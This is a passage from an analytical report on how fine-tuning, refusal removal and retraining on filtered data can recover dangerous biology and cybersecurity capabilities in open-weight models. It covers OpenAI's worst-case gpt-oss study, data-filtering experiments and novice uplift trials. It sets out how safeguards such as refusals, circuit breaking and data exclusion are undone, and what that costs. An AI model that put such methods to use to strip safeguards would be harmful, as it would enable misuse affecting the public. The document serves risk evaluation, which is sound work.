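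Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a tuned copy's higher score on a dangerous task might reflect fewer refusals rather than greater ability. Screening does not catch every harmful fine-tuning job. The best automated audit in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Fine-tuning results from ordinary fields probably carry over best to fields where a program can check the answers, and so better to cybersecurity than to biology. Automatic checking also favours cybersecurity when a model makes repeated attempts. Reinforcement tuning could plausibly raise ability in some parts of cybersecurity much as it does in ordinary programming. In biology, training on multiple-choice questions could improve a model's test score without making its laboratory plans more useful.

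Good training examples are also harder to get for dangerous tasks. An airline has thousands of past requests with known labels, but a novice planning something dangerous is unlikely to have even 50 reliable examples and may not be able to tell good ones from bad. A specialist could write them but needs less help. Customers of a hosted service also have to get the data past the provider's screening. A rise from 41% to 97% on an ordinary task is therefore a poor guide to what a malicious novice could gain. It is a better guide for a skilled group with its own data, though a dangerous project would still involve many steps that training on short examples may not improve.

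### What a trial with vetted users would measure

A trial could recruit vetted specialists, randomly assign them to prompting or fine-tuning, and give them harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for harmful ones. Both groups would use the same base model and have the same total time, including time to prepare data.

Some participants will not get a tuned copy, because the provider rejects their data or blocks the result, and they will go back to prompting. Suppose, with invented figures, that prompting gives 35% success, a tuned copy gives 50%, and 60% of the tuning group get a copy. If skill doesn't affect who gets one, the group averages 44%. The service as offered therefore adds 9 points, although a working copy adds 15. By the same sample-size formula as before, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting the 15-point difference takes about 170 people per group,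 and detecting the 9-point difference takes about 460.

The researchers would also need to test each model's refusals before and after tuning, on both legitimate and disallowed requests. Testing a helpful-only version before and after the same training would show how much of the gain comes from greater ability rather than fewer refusals. A third group tuning on unrelated data would show whether any training has the same effect, and a fourth using the provider's newest chat model would show whether tuning an older model helps more than using the newest one.

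The choice of service affects whether anyone can repeat the trial. OpenAI disables fine-tuned models when it retires their base model, and new organisations can no longer create replacements. Inkling would be a safer choice for repeating the trial, because researchers can keep the original weights even if the hosted service changes.

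## Open-weight models fine-tuned for the worst case

Anyone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it without a provider checking the training data or blocking the result. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so one that wants to know what such a person could achieve has to find out beforehand. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports the results.

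Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI objected that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify. For example, OpenAI reported that on one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

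### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in the dangerous field, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one. OpenAI played the attacker, using the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, and few real attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI also noted that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

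Some groups could still do more than this imagined attacker. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before release, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider that case.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to get better at dangerous tasks. A further stage of training brought refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving the model's scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI trained the model separately for dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. It did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the other risk its safety framework tracks, because it considered gpt-oss far from dangerous in that area and did not expect a little more training to change that.

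For biology, OpenAI compared the tuned model with three open-weight models that it had not fine-tuned: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. To estimate what web access would add to an open-weight model, it also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3. In biology, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get by evading the hosted model's safeguards. In cybersecurity, it used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

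OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too. The margin in biology may have been small, since OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

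### Biology: large gains, mostly from refusals and browsing

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and gave it biology examples from public and in-house sources. Some examples targeted the model's weakest skill relative to experts, finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI then ran four internal tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
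|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80%, from the experts' most common answers | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory protocols) | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in protocols that are not online) | 80th percentile of 12 experts with doctorates | Lower | Higher, by a statistically significant margin |

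The tuned model remained below the expert baseline on both protocol tests, despite the extra examples. OpenAI also tried asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores.

OpenAI attributed most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. The released model had refused often on only one of the four tests, Gryphon Free Response. Removing refusals can therefore explain the jump on that test but very little of the change on the other three, which must have come mostly from browsing and further training. Browsing doesn't require access to the weights, since a provider can build it into a chat product, and gpt-oss could already use a browser before this training. People who can't retrain the model could therefore get much of the measured gain too.

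SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped OpenAI run four more automated tests, covering work with pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included, so the tests did not compare the tuned gpt-oss with the best open-weight model available at release.

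### Cybersecurity: little gain from any method

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. The model had a command line, common security tools and a web browser. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no sign of cheating.

The final tests were professional-level challenges that the model had not trained on, and five simulated networks in which it had to carry out a multi-step attack. OpenAI rated four of the networks easy and one medium. It had no human scores for comparison but expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

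Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence interval of the old one. No version of gpt-oss beat o3. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

OpenAI also tried to improve the results by fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and by having gpt-oss propose several possible next steps and choose the best one. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

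An attacker could also simply keep trying. OpenAI estimated how far this would go by fitting a curve to the scores from repeated attempts:

share solved after k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and each further attempt helps less if α is lower. For example, if p is 10%, it takes 14 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success when α is 1, and 174 when α is 0.5.

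OpenAI estimated from the curve fitted to gpt-oss that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. The exact number deserves little weight because it is an extrapolation. OpenAI thought that a well-resourced group could make this many attempts in private, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. Hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would be much more likely to attract attention.

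### Why the two fields differed

Removing refusals and adding browsing, which had produced most of the improvement in biology, had almost no effect in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests. Even after OpenAI had trained the model to solve challenges with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

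That left the extra training. Many of the biology questions depended on facts that the model could look up, but most failures in the cybersecurity tests came from poor general working habits. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively to carry out long tasks before OpenAI began this study, and training on 264 more challenges did little to change those habits.

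This result does not necessarily contradict the expectation that fine-tuning will help more in fields where a program can check the answers, such as cybersecurity. Automatic checking makes the training possible, but how much the training adds also depends on how much similar training the model has already had, and gpt-oss had already had a lot. A model with less might have gained more from the same 264 challenges.

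The cybersecurity result also applies only to a model that does not refuse. If a developer released the weights of a model like Claude Fable 5.1, whose filters blocked it on exploit benchmarks, the gap between chat and open weights could be very large even without further training. The score of 0% on easy simulated networks in OpenAI's study also came from models of mid-2025, and capabilities have risen since. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report from April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits without human guidance.

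### Does the evidence support a small marginal risk?

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and that the marginal risk was small. The results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

OpenAI compared a tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. Let T(g) be the score of gpt-oss after tuning, and let U(r) and T(r) be a rival's scores before and after the same tuning. The measured lead splits into two parts:

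T(g) − U(r) = [T(g) − T(r)] + [T(r) − U(r)]

The second part is the improvement the rival would have gained from tuning. Suppose the tuned gpt-oss scores 50% and the untuned rival scores 46%, but the rival would reach 49% with tuning. The measured lead is then 4 points, and the real lead is 1 point. Unless tuning would have made the rival worse, the measured lead is at least as large as the real one, which strengthens OpenAI's case.

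The argument works only if OpenAI got nearly as much capability out of gpt-oss as anyone could. OpenAI listed several reasons it might not have. Its training data was fairly small and had gaps, including no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had obtained better results by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI also did not try training longer on the biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker who did better on these points would widen gpt-oss's lead over existing models, unless the same methods improved those models equally.

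The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than the one with open-weight models, because the public could not use the helpful-only o3. An attacker who already knew how to get past the hosted o3's safeguards would gain little from gpt-oss, but one who did not could gain more.

Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in a dangerous project. No novices took part in the study, although OpenAI defines the High level in biology by how much a model helps novices.

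The scores were also imprecise. OpenAI acknowledged that some confidence intervals were several points wide, especially in cybersecurity. It labelled the cybersecurity intervals as 95% intervals but calculated them from the 5th and 95th percentiles, which span only 90% of the estimates. True 95% intervals would be wider.

Outsiders cannot check how far below High the tuned model was. OpenAI's rules limited METR to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them, including one to report separate results for the version with only its refusals removed. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement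 and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but it did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI warned that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The study gives good evidence that the marginal risk in cybersecurity was small at the time of release, because every method OpenAI tried left gpt-oss at or below o3's level, and o3 was weak on the harder tests. The evidence is weaker in biology, where the tuned model was usually the strongest of the open-weight models tested and OpenAI did not publish how far it was from the High level.

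### Which later releases had a similar test

Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, examined the documentation of open-weight models released between January and October 2025. They took the most downloaded language or multimodal model family from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Z.AI. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of a modified version. Some of the other models came out before OpenAI had published its method, and developers may have run tests they did not report. *Beyond the Binary* also reports that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that there are no commonly adopted standards.

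The survey by Casper and colleagues did not cover Mistral, Moonshot or Xiaomi, or anything DeepSeek, Z.AI or OpenAI released after October 2025. It is unclear how many of those releases came with a worst-case test. Three open-weight releases from the summer of 2026 show how much the evidence can vary.

| Release | Version with refusals removed | Trained to be better at dangerous tasks | Published result |
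|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Yes | Yes | Scores and comparisons with other models |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | Yes | Not mentioned | Conclusion in words, without scores |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Chemistry and biology scores for the released model |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, August 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Account of a staged release, without scores |

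The helpful-only test of Inkling came closest to fine-tuning for the worst case. Thinking Machines described it as a study of worst-case capabilities, but its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the aim more modestly, as estimating the ability that remains once the safeguards are gone. The company also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, including FAR.AI, which tested it on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. According to Thinking Machines, the outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Without scores, readers cannot tell how close the comparison was.

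The gpt-oss results suggest that if OpenAI had tested only a helpful-only model, with its refusals removed, it would have found the large gain on Gryphon Free Response but missed whatever browsing and biology training added on the other tests. It would have missed very little in cybersecurity.

Meta took a different approach with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a well-equipped home computer. Its model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page, compares it with two models of similar size and with the larger Kimi K3 on six chemistry and biology benchmarks. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six, including virology troubleshooting (37.0% against 48.0%). Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred the cybersecurity rating because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, an earlier Meta model that it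 had already rated as moderate risk or lower.

Refusals probably did not lower Meta's biology scores much, since gpt-oss rarely refused on tests of this kind. But the scores don't measure what a user could add with further training. The comparison with Kimi K3 also has limited value for someone who can run a 30-billion-parameter model at home but not a much larger one, because their best alternative is another small model. Muse Glimmer scored higher than both of the similar-sized models on two of the six benchmarks.

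Meta said it left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of an earlier open-weight model, Code World Model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most malicious users, but an expert can fine-tune a model once and share the result with everyone else.

### Why Concordia AI and Z.AI judge weights by the strongest attacker

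The possibility of sharing a modified model is central to the framework by Tse and colleagues. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Their framework sorts the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups:

- ordinary users, who do not change the weights and rely on tools that others have made;
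- skilled developers, who can do modest fine-tuning on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise, data, money and computing power are comparable to those of a developer.

A company that hosts a model can admit some of these groups and exclude others, but releasing the weights gives all four access. A professional team or well-resourced actor can then remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can download without having the skills to alter it themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that developers should assess open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, rather than by what the released model does. Developers can assess a hosted model with its refusals and monitoring in place, because the provider controls the version that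 people use.

Toh and Jain (2026) similarly argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation of the original model provides little information about later versions, because nobody has to test an altered copy before using or sharing it.

The reasoning is strongest for changes that people can pass on as a file. A model trained not to refuse, or to be better at biology, works for anyone who downloads it. A well-resourced actor also has advantages that are harder to share, such as the hardware to run a very large model or the ability to recognise a wrong answer. The worst-case score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the altered model could do, but it overstates what an ordinary user would achieve with it.

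The framework recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of released capability than a hosted one. This makes sense if the developer has tested only the released version, since the lower limit allows for what fine-tuning might add. If the developer has already measured a maliciously fine-tuned version, lowering the limit for that reason would count the effect of fine-tuning twice. Other factors, such as the larger number of possible attackers and the lack of monitoring, could still justify a lower limit.

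Tse and colleagues also recommend sorting releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for an altered model, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A study like OpenAI's supplies the evidence needed to put a model in the green zone, because it tests an altered version directly. Under the framework, developers should also retest a model after major changes and review whether small increases in risk have added up across successive releases.

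Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The stages gave defenders time to prepare, but once the weights were published, anyone could download and alter the model. The framework describes worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before such a release, but reports no results from such a test for GLM-5.3.

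A developer that runs the test still has to leave a margin for capabilities it failed to find. Simulated tampering gives a better lower bound on what an attacker could extract, because an attacker with better data or another method might get more. Tse and colleagues instead describe it as giving a tighter upper bound. Casper and colleagues note that most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also alter a model by merging it with others or editing its weights directly. They also note that there is no standard procedure for choosing which changes to test.

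## Whether fine-tuning can restore knowledge left out of training

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can leave hazardous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with some biology texts for gpt-oss. This is called data filtering or data exclusion. Unlike refusal training, it tries to prevent the model from learning the material at all. Someone with the weights can still train the model on the missing material, so the protection depends on how much training it takes to restore the knowledge and how hard the material is to obtain.

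### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Even the most elaborate filter used less than 1% of the computing power required for training.

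The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

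| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, choices shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, choices rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filters had little effect on general ability. They cut the biology scores by 8 to 12 points, but even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of biology. A stronger model would have more knowledge for filters to remove, and possibly more for an attacker to recover.

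O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on papers about the excluded topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as the post-training safeguards in the same study.

In a University of Oxford announcement, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

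*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) interprets the same result as showing that up to 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance. It estimates that one such training run costs about $50, assuming that the 17 hours on two processors reported in *Deep Ignorance* covered all four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost at the same hourly price would be $170. Either way, computing power is a very small obstacle compared with training one of these models from scratch, which took about 15,600 processor-hours.

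Data may be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training material. That estimate seems plausible for knowledge that only experts can write down, but less convincing for knowledge already in published papers, since part of the $200,000 went toward the tests.

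### Was the knowledge missing or only hidden?

Fine-tuning can *restore* knowledge that the filter kept out, or *reveal* knowledge that the model already had, as it did with the password-locked models.

The best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge is that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on their biology scores. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics. The circuit-broken models evidently still had the knowledge, and almost any further training could restore access to it.

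O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored lower merely because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. Training on nearly 99,000 such questions, screened with the same list of terms, raised the unfiltered model's biology score by 2.1 points and a filtered model's by 2.0, so the gap between them stayed at almost 10 points.

Altering the filtered models' internal activity, without teaching them new biology, raised their multiple-choice scores when they saw all the choices together but not when they rated each choice separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at guessing. If so, a higher multiple-choice score after tampering is poor evidence that a model has regained knowledge.

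Filtering may work only for some kinds of material. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that removing an entire scientific or engineering domain can create a durable safeguard, but removing niche topics or examples of simple behaviour, such as toxic language, does not. They note that one study found the filtering of gpt-oss ineffective, although developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

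### Models that read DNA and proteins

Some biological models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and their developers often release the weights. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded viral sequences.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 viral genomes. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. On 12 genomes held out of the fine-tuning, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control copy fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant.

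Black and colleagues also tested predictions about mutations in a virus that none of the copies had seen. The retrained model scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original and the control did no better than chance, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Retraining therefore recovered some ability, but on this task it added nothing to what people could already do with other software.

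Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a faster recovery in the same version of Evo 2. They trained the model further for 0.72 hours on an H100 processor, using data that included close relatives of a held-out viral species. The model then predicted sequences from that species about as well as harmless sequences of a kind it had originally trained on. Recovery was much weaker when the researchers held out a whole genus, the next larger biological group. In one case, perplexity (which is lower when predictions are better) fell by about 20% but stayed above its level for harmless sequences. In the other, 2,000 training steps produced no significant improvement.

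On a broader set of mutation tests, fine-tuning Evo 2 for 28.9 processor-hours raised the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose training data had not been filtered in this way. Wei and colleagues also got comparable predictions without changing Evo 2, by using labelled examples to fit a simple formula to its internal activity. The labelled examples may have supplied part of that result, but it still suggests that Evo 2 had learned useful patterns from the sequences left in its training data.

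### Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered twin

Neither study of Evo 2 could say how much of the lost ability had returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues solved this by training filtered and unfiltered versions of ESM-2, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. If F₀ and F₁ are the filtered model's scores before and after further training, and N₀ is the score of its unfiltered twin, the share restored is

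R = (F₁ − F₀) / (N₀ − F₀)

Leaving viral proteins out of training lowered performance on viral tasks, more so in larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Training on the missing proteins then brought R to about 1 at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 H100-hours and cost $47 to $79. The restored model did slightly worse on non-viral proteins than before. On viral tasks, it performed almost exactly like its unfiltered counterpart, even when both received further training.

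R can mislead when the extra training would help any model. Maiwald and colleagues also trained the filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, which raised its correlation score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. That increase equals 63% of the original gap of about 0.116 between the filtered and unfiltered versions. But the same training also improved the unfiltered version, which remained 0.091 ahead, so the gap shrank by only about a fifth.

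The results partly support controlling access to data as well as to models. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, so the models were not simply inferring the missing material from related families. For protein models, however, most of the relevant sequences are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* therefore describes data exclusion as slowing adversaries rather than blocking them, and notes that retraining has historically taken time and skill.

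### Do larger models resist better?

Later experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*, so they extend its findings but do not replicate them at a larger scale. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering reduced performance more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters in Rathi and Radford's study and up to 5 billion in another.

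The evidence on how much training recovery takes is less consistent. In the protein models, larger versions needed more computing power and more tokens to recover. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found no such increase in tokens for language models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training data most closely related to it. The filtered models then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 130,000 tokens, and the largest, with about 1 billion, needed 100,000.

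That is about 3,000 times less text than the filtered models withstood in *Deep Ignorance*. But the two studies measured recovery differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, well before it can answer difficult questions about their content. The studies also covered different subjects and used different filters and model sizes.

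Glarou and Jaggi tried to make recovery harder by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. For the largest model, this raised the amount of text needed for recovery about 20-fold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. The model's general performance barely changed, although it lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, an H100 would still finish training on 2.09 million tokens in less than a minute.

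The table compares the computing costs. The dollar figures for Evo 2 use the price of $4 per H100-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, and none of the figures includes the cost of finding data or hiring someone to do the work.

| Filtered model | What further training achieved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Recovery disputed | About $50 to $170 |
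| Evo 2, 7 billion | Good prediction of a species related to the training data | About $3 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | Mutation predictions close to an unfiltered model's | About $116 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion | Viral performance equal to its unfiltered twin's | $47 to $79 |
| *DETER*, 1 billion | Prediction of medical papers equal to an unfiltered model's | A few cents at most |

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

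A user may not need to retrain a filtered model if the missing facts fit into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the "open-book" version, where the model received the abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training when the model also had the abstract.

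These questions were designed to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, which is much easier than planning a project from scattered sources. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the uplift may be small. The model could still help someone who finds the right papers but can't understand them.

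### What filtering changes in a comparison of access styles

The difference in success rate between chat and open-weight access depends on whether the developer relied on refusals or on filtering the training data. In the earlier invented example, removing the refusals raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, a difference of 30 points. Suppose a filtered version of the model has a 12% success rate in both settings, even without refusals, because it never learned the relevant material. If someone with the weights retrains it on that material, their success rate rises to 36% and the difference becomes 24 points. But if chat and open-weight users can both paste in the right documents, they might all reach 32% without retraining, and the difference would disappear.

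A helpful-only test of this filtered model would measure the 12% but not the 36%. To estimate the worst case, a tester has to train the model on the excluded subject and report the amount of data, the expert time and the computing cost. Chat users and people with the weights should also get the same documents and search tools.

Secure fine-tuning may differ more from open-weight access when a model's training data has been filtered. Harmless-looking examples may be enough to reveal a hidden ability, but restoring missing knowledge usually requires uploading text that contains it, which should be easier for a provider to catch. A provider can also screen documents that users paste into a chat.

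Filtering can also help a provider offer different access to different users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest hosting a filtered model and connecting it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explores another approach, which concentrates hazardous knowledge in particular parameters during training so that the developer can remove them later. According to Maiwald and colleagues, a single training run can then produce two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it. The second model would still need the same retraining tests before its developer released the weights.

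## Trials in which people use chat models for biology and weapons planning

A developer that filters hazardous biology out of a model assumes that people could have used that information. Researchers test this assumption by giving people tasks and comparing the results of those who can use a model with the results of those who have only the internet. These trials are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but unlike benchmarks, they include the effects of people wording prompts badly, ignoring good answers and following wrong ones.

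Two trials from February 2026 compared novices using chat models with internet-only groups, and their results appear to disagree. The novices with chat models did far better on biology problems at a computer in one trial, but were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory procedures in the other.

### Biology problems at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered many short questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using the internet and AI models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program. Each usually did one long coding task, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many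 of the short questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

Participants in the model condition had chat access to several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with safeguards in place. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio:

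odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

where p₁ is accuracy with models and p₀ is accuracy without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two accuracies themselves is closer to 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

The gains appeared on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The exception was a long virology task in which both groups received the scientific paper that the task was based on. The internet-only group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search for information, where the models would have helped most.

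Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Extra time may explain part of that lead, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. The trial was small for the number of tasks it covered. Ten people answered all the short questions between them, with only two people on most questions, so one or two unusually capable participants could have shifted the averages.

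According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards. The figure comes from AI models' coding of the notes participants wrote about their work, not from a survey question, and it counts everyone whose notes gave no sign of difficulty. The suggested topics for the notes didn't mention refusals, so some participants may have met refusals without reporting them. The coding was probably also noisy, because it recorded refusals by an AI model for 22% of participants in the internet-only condition. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the safeguards did not prevent uplift, because it happened while they were switched on.

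### When the model does better alone

The models often scored higher without a novice's help. In the table, the first column is the average for novices using models.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Work with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of the models) |
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
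| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best model) |

On molecular biology methods, someone who copied the model's answers would have scored almost twice as high as the novices did. Novices often second-guessed the models. The coded notes suggest that 83% tried to check the models' answers and about half were unsure what to do when models gave conflicting answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense when the model is more accurate than the user, but a novice is badly placed to judge when it is.

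The results on Humanity's Last Exam show that a person can also add to what a model can do alone. The novices had up to four hours per question and could compare several models and search the web. Some found exam questions posted online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that test early.

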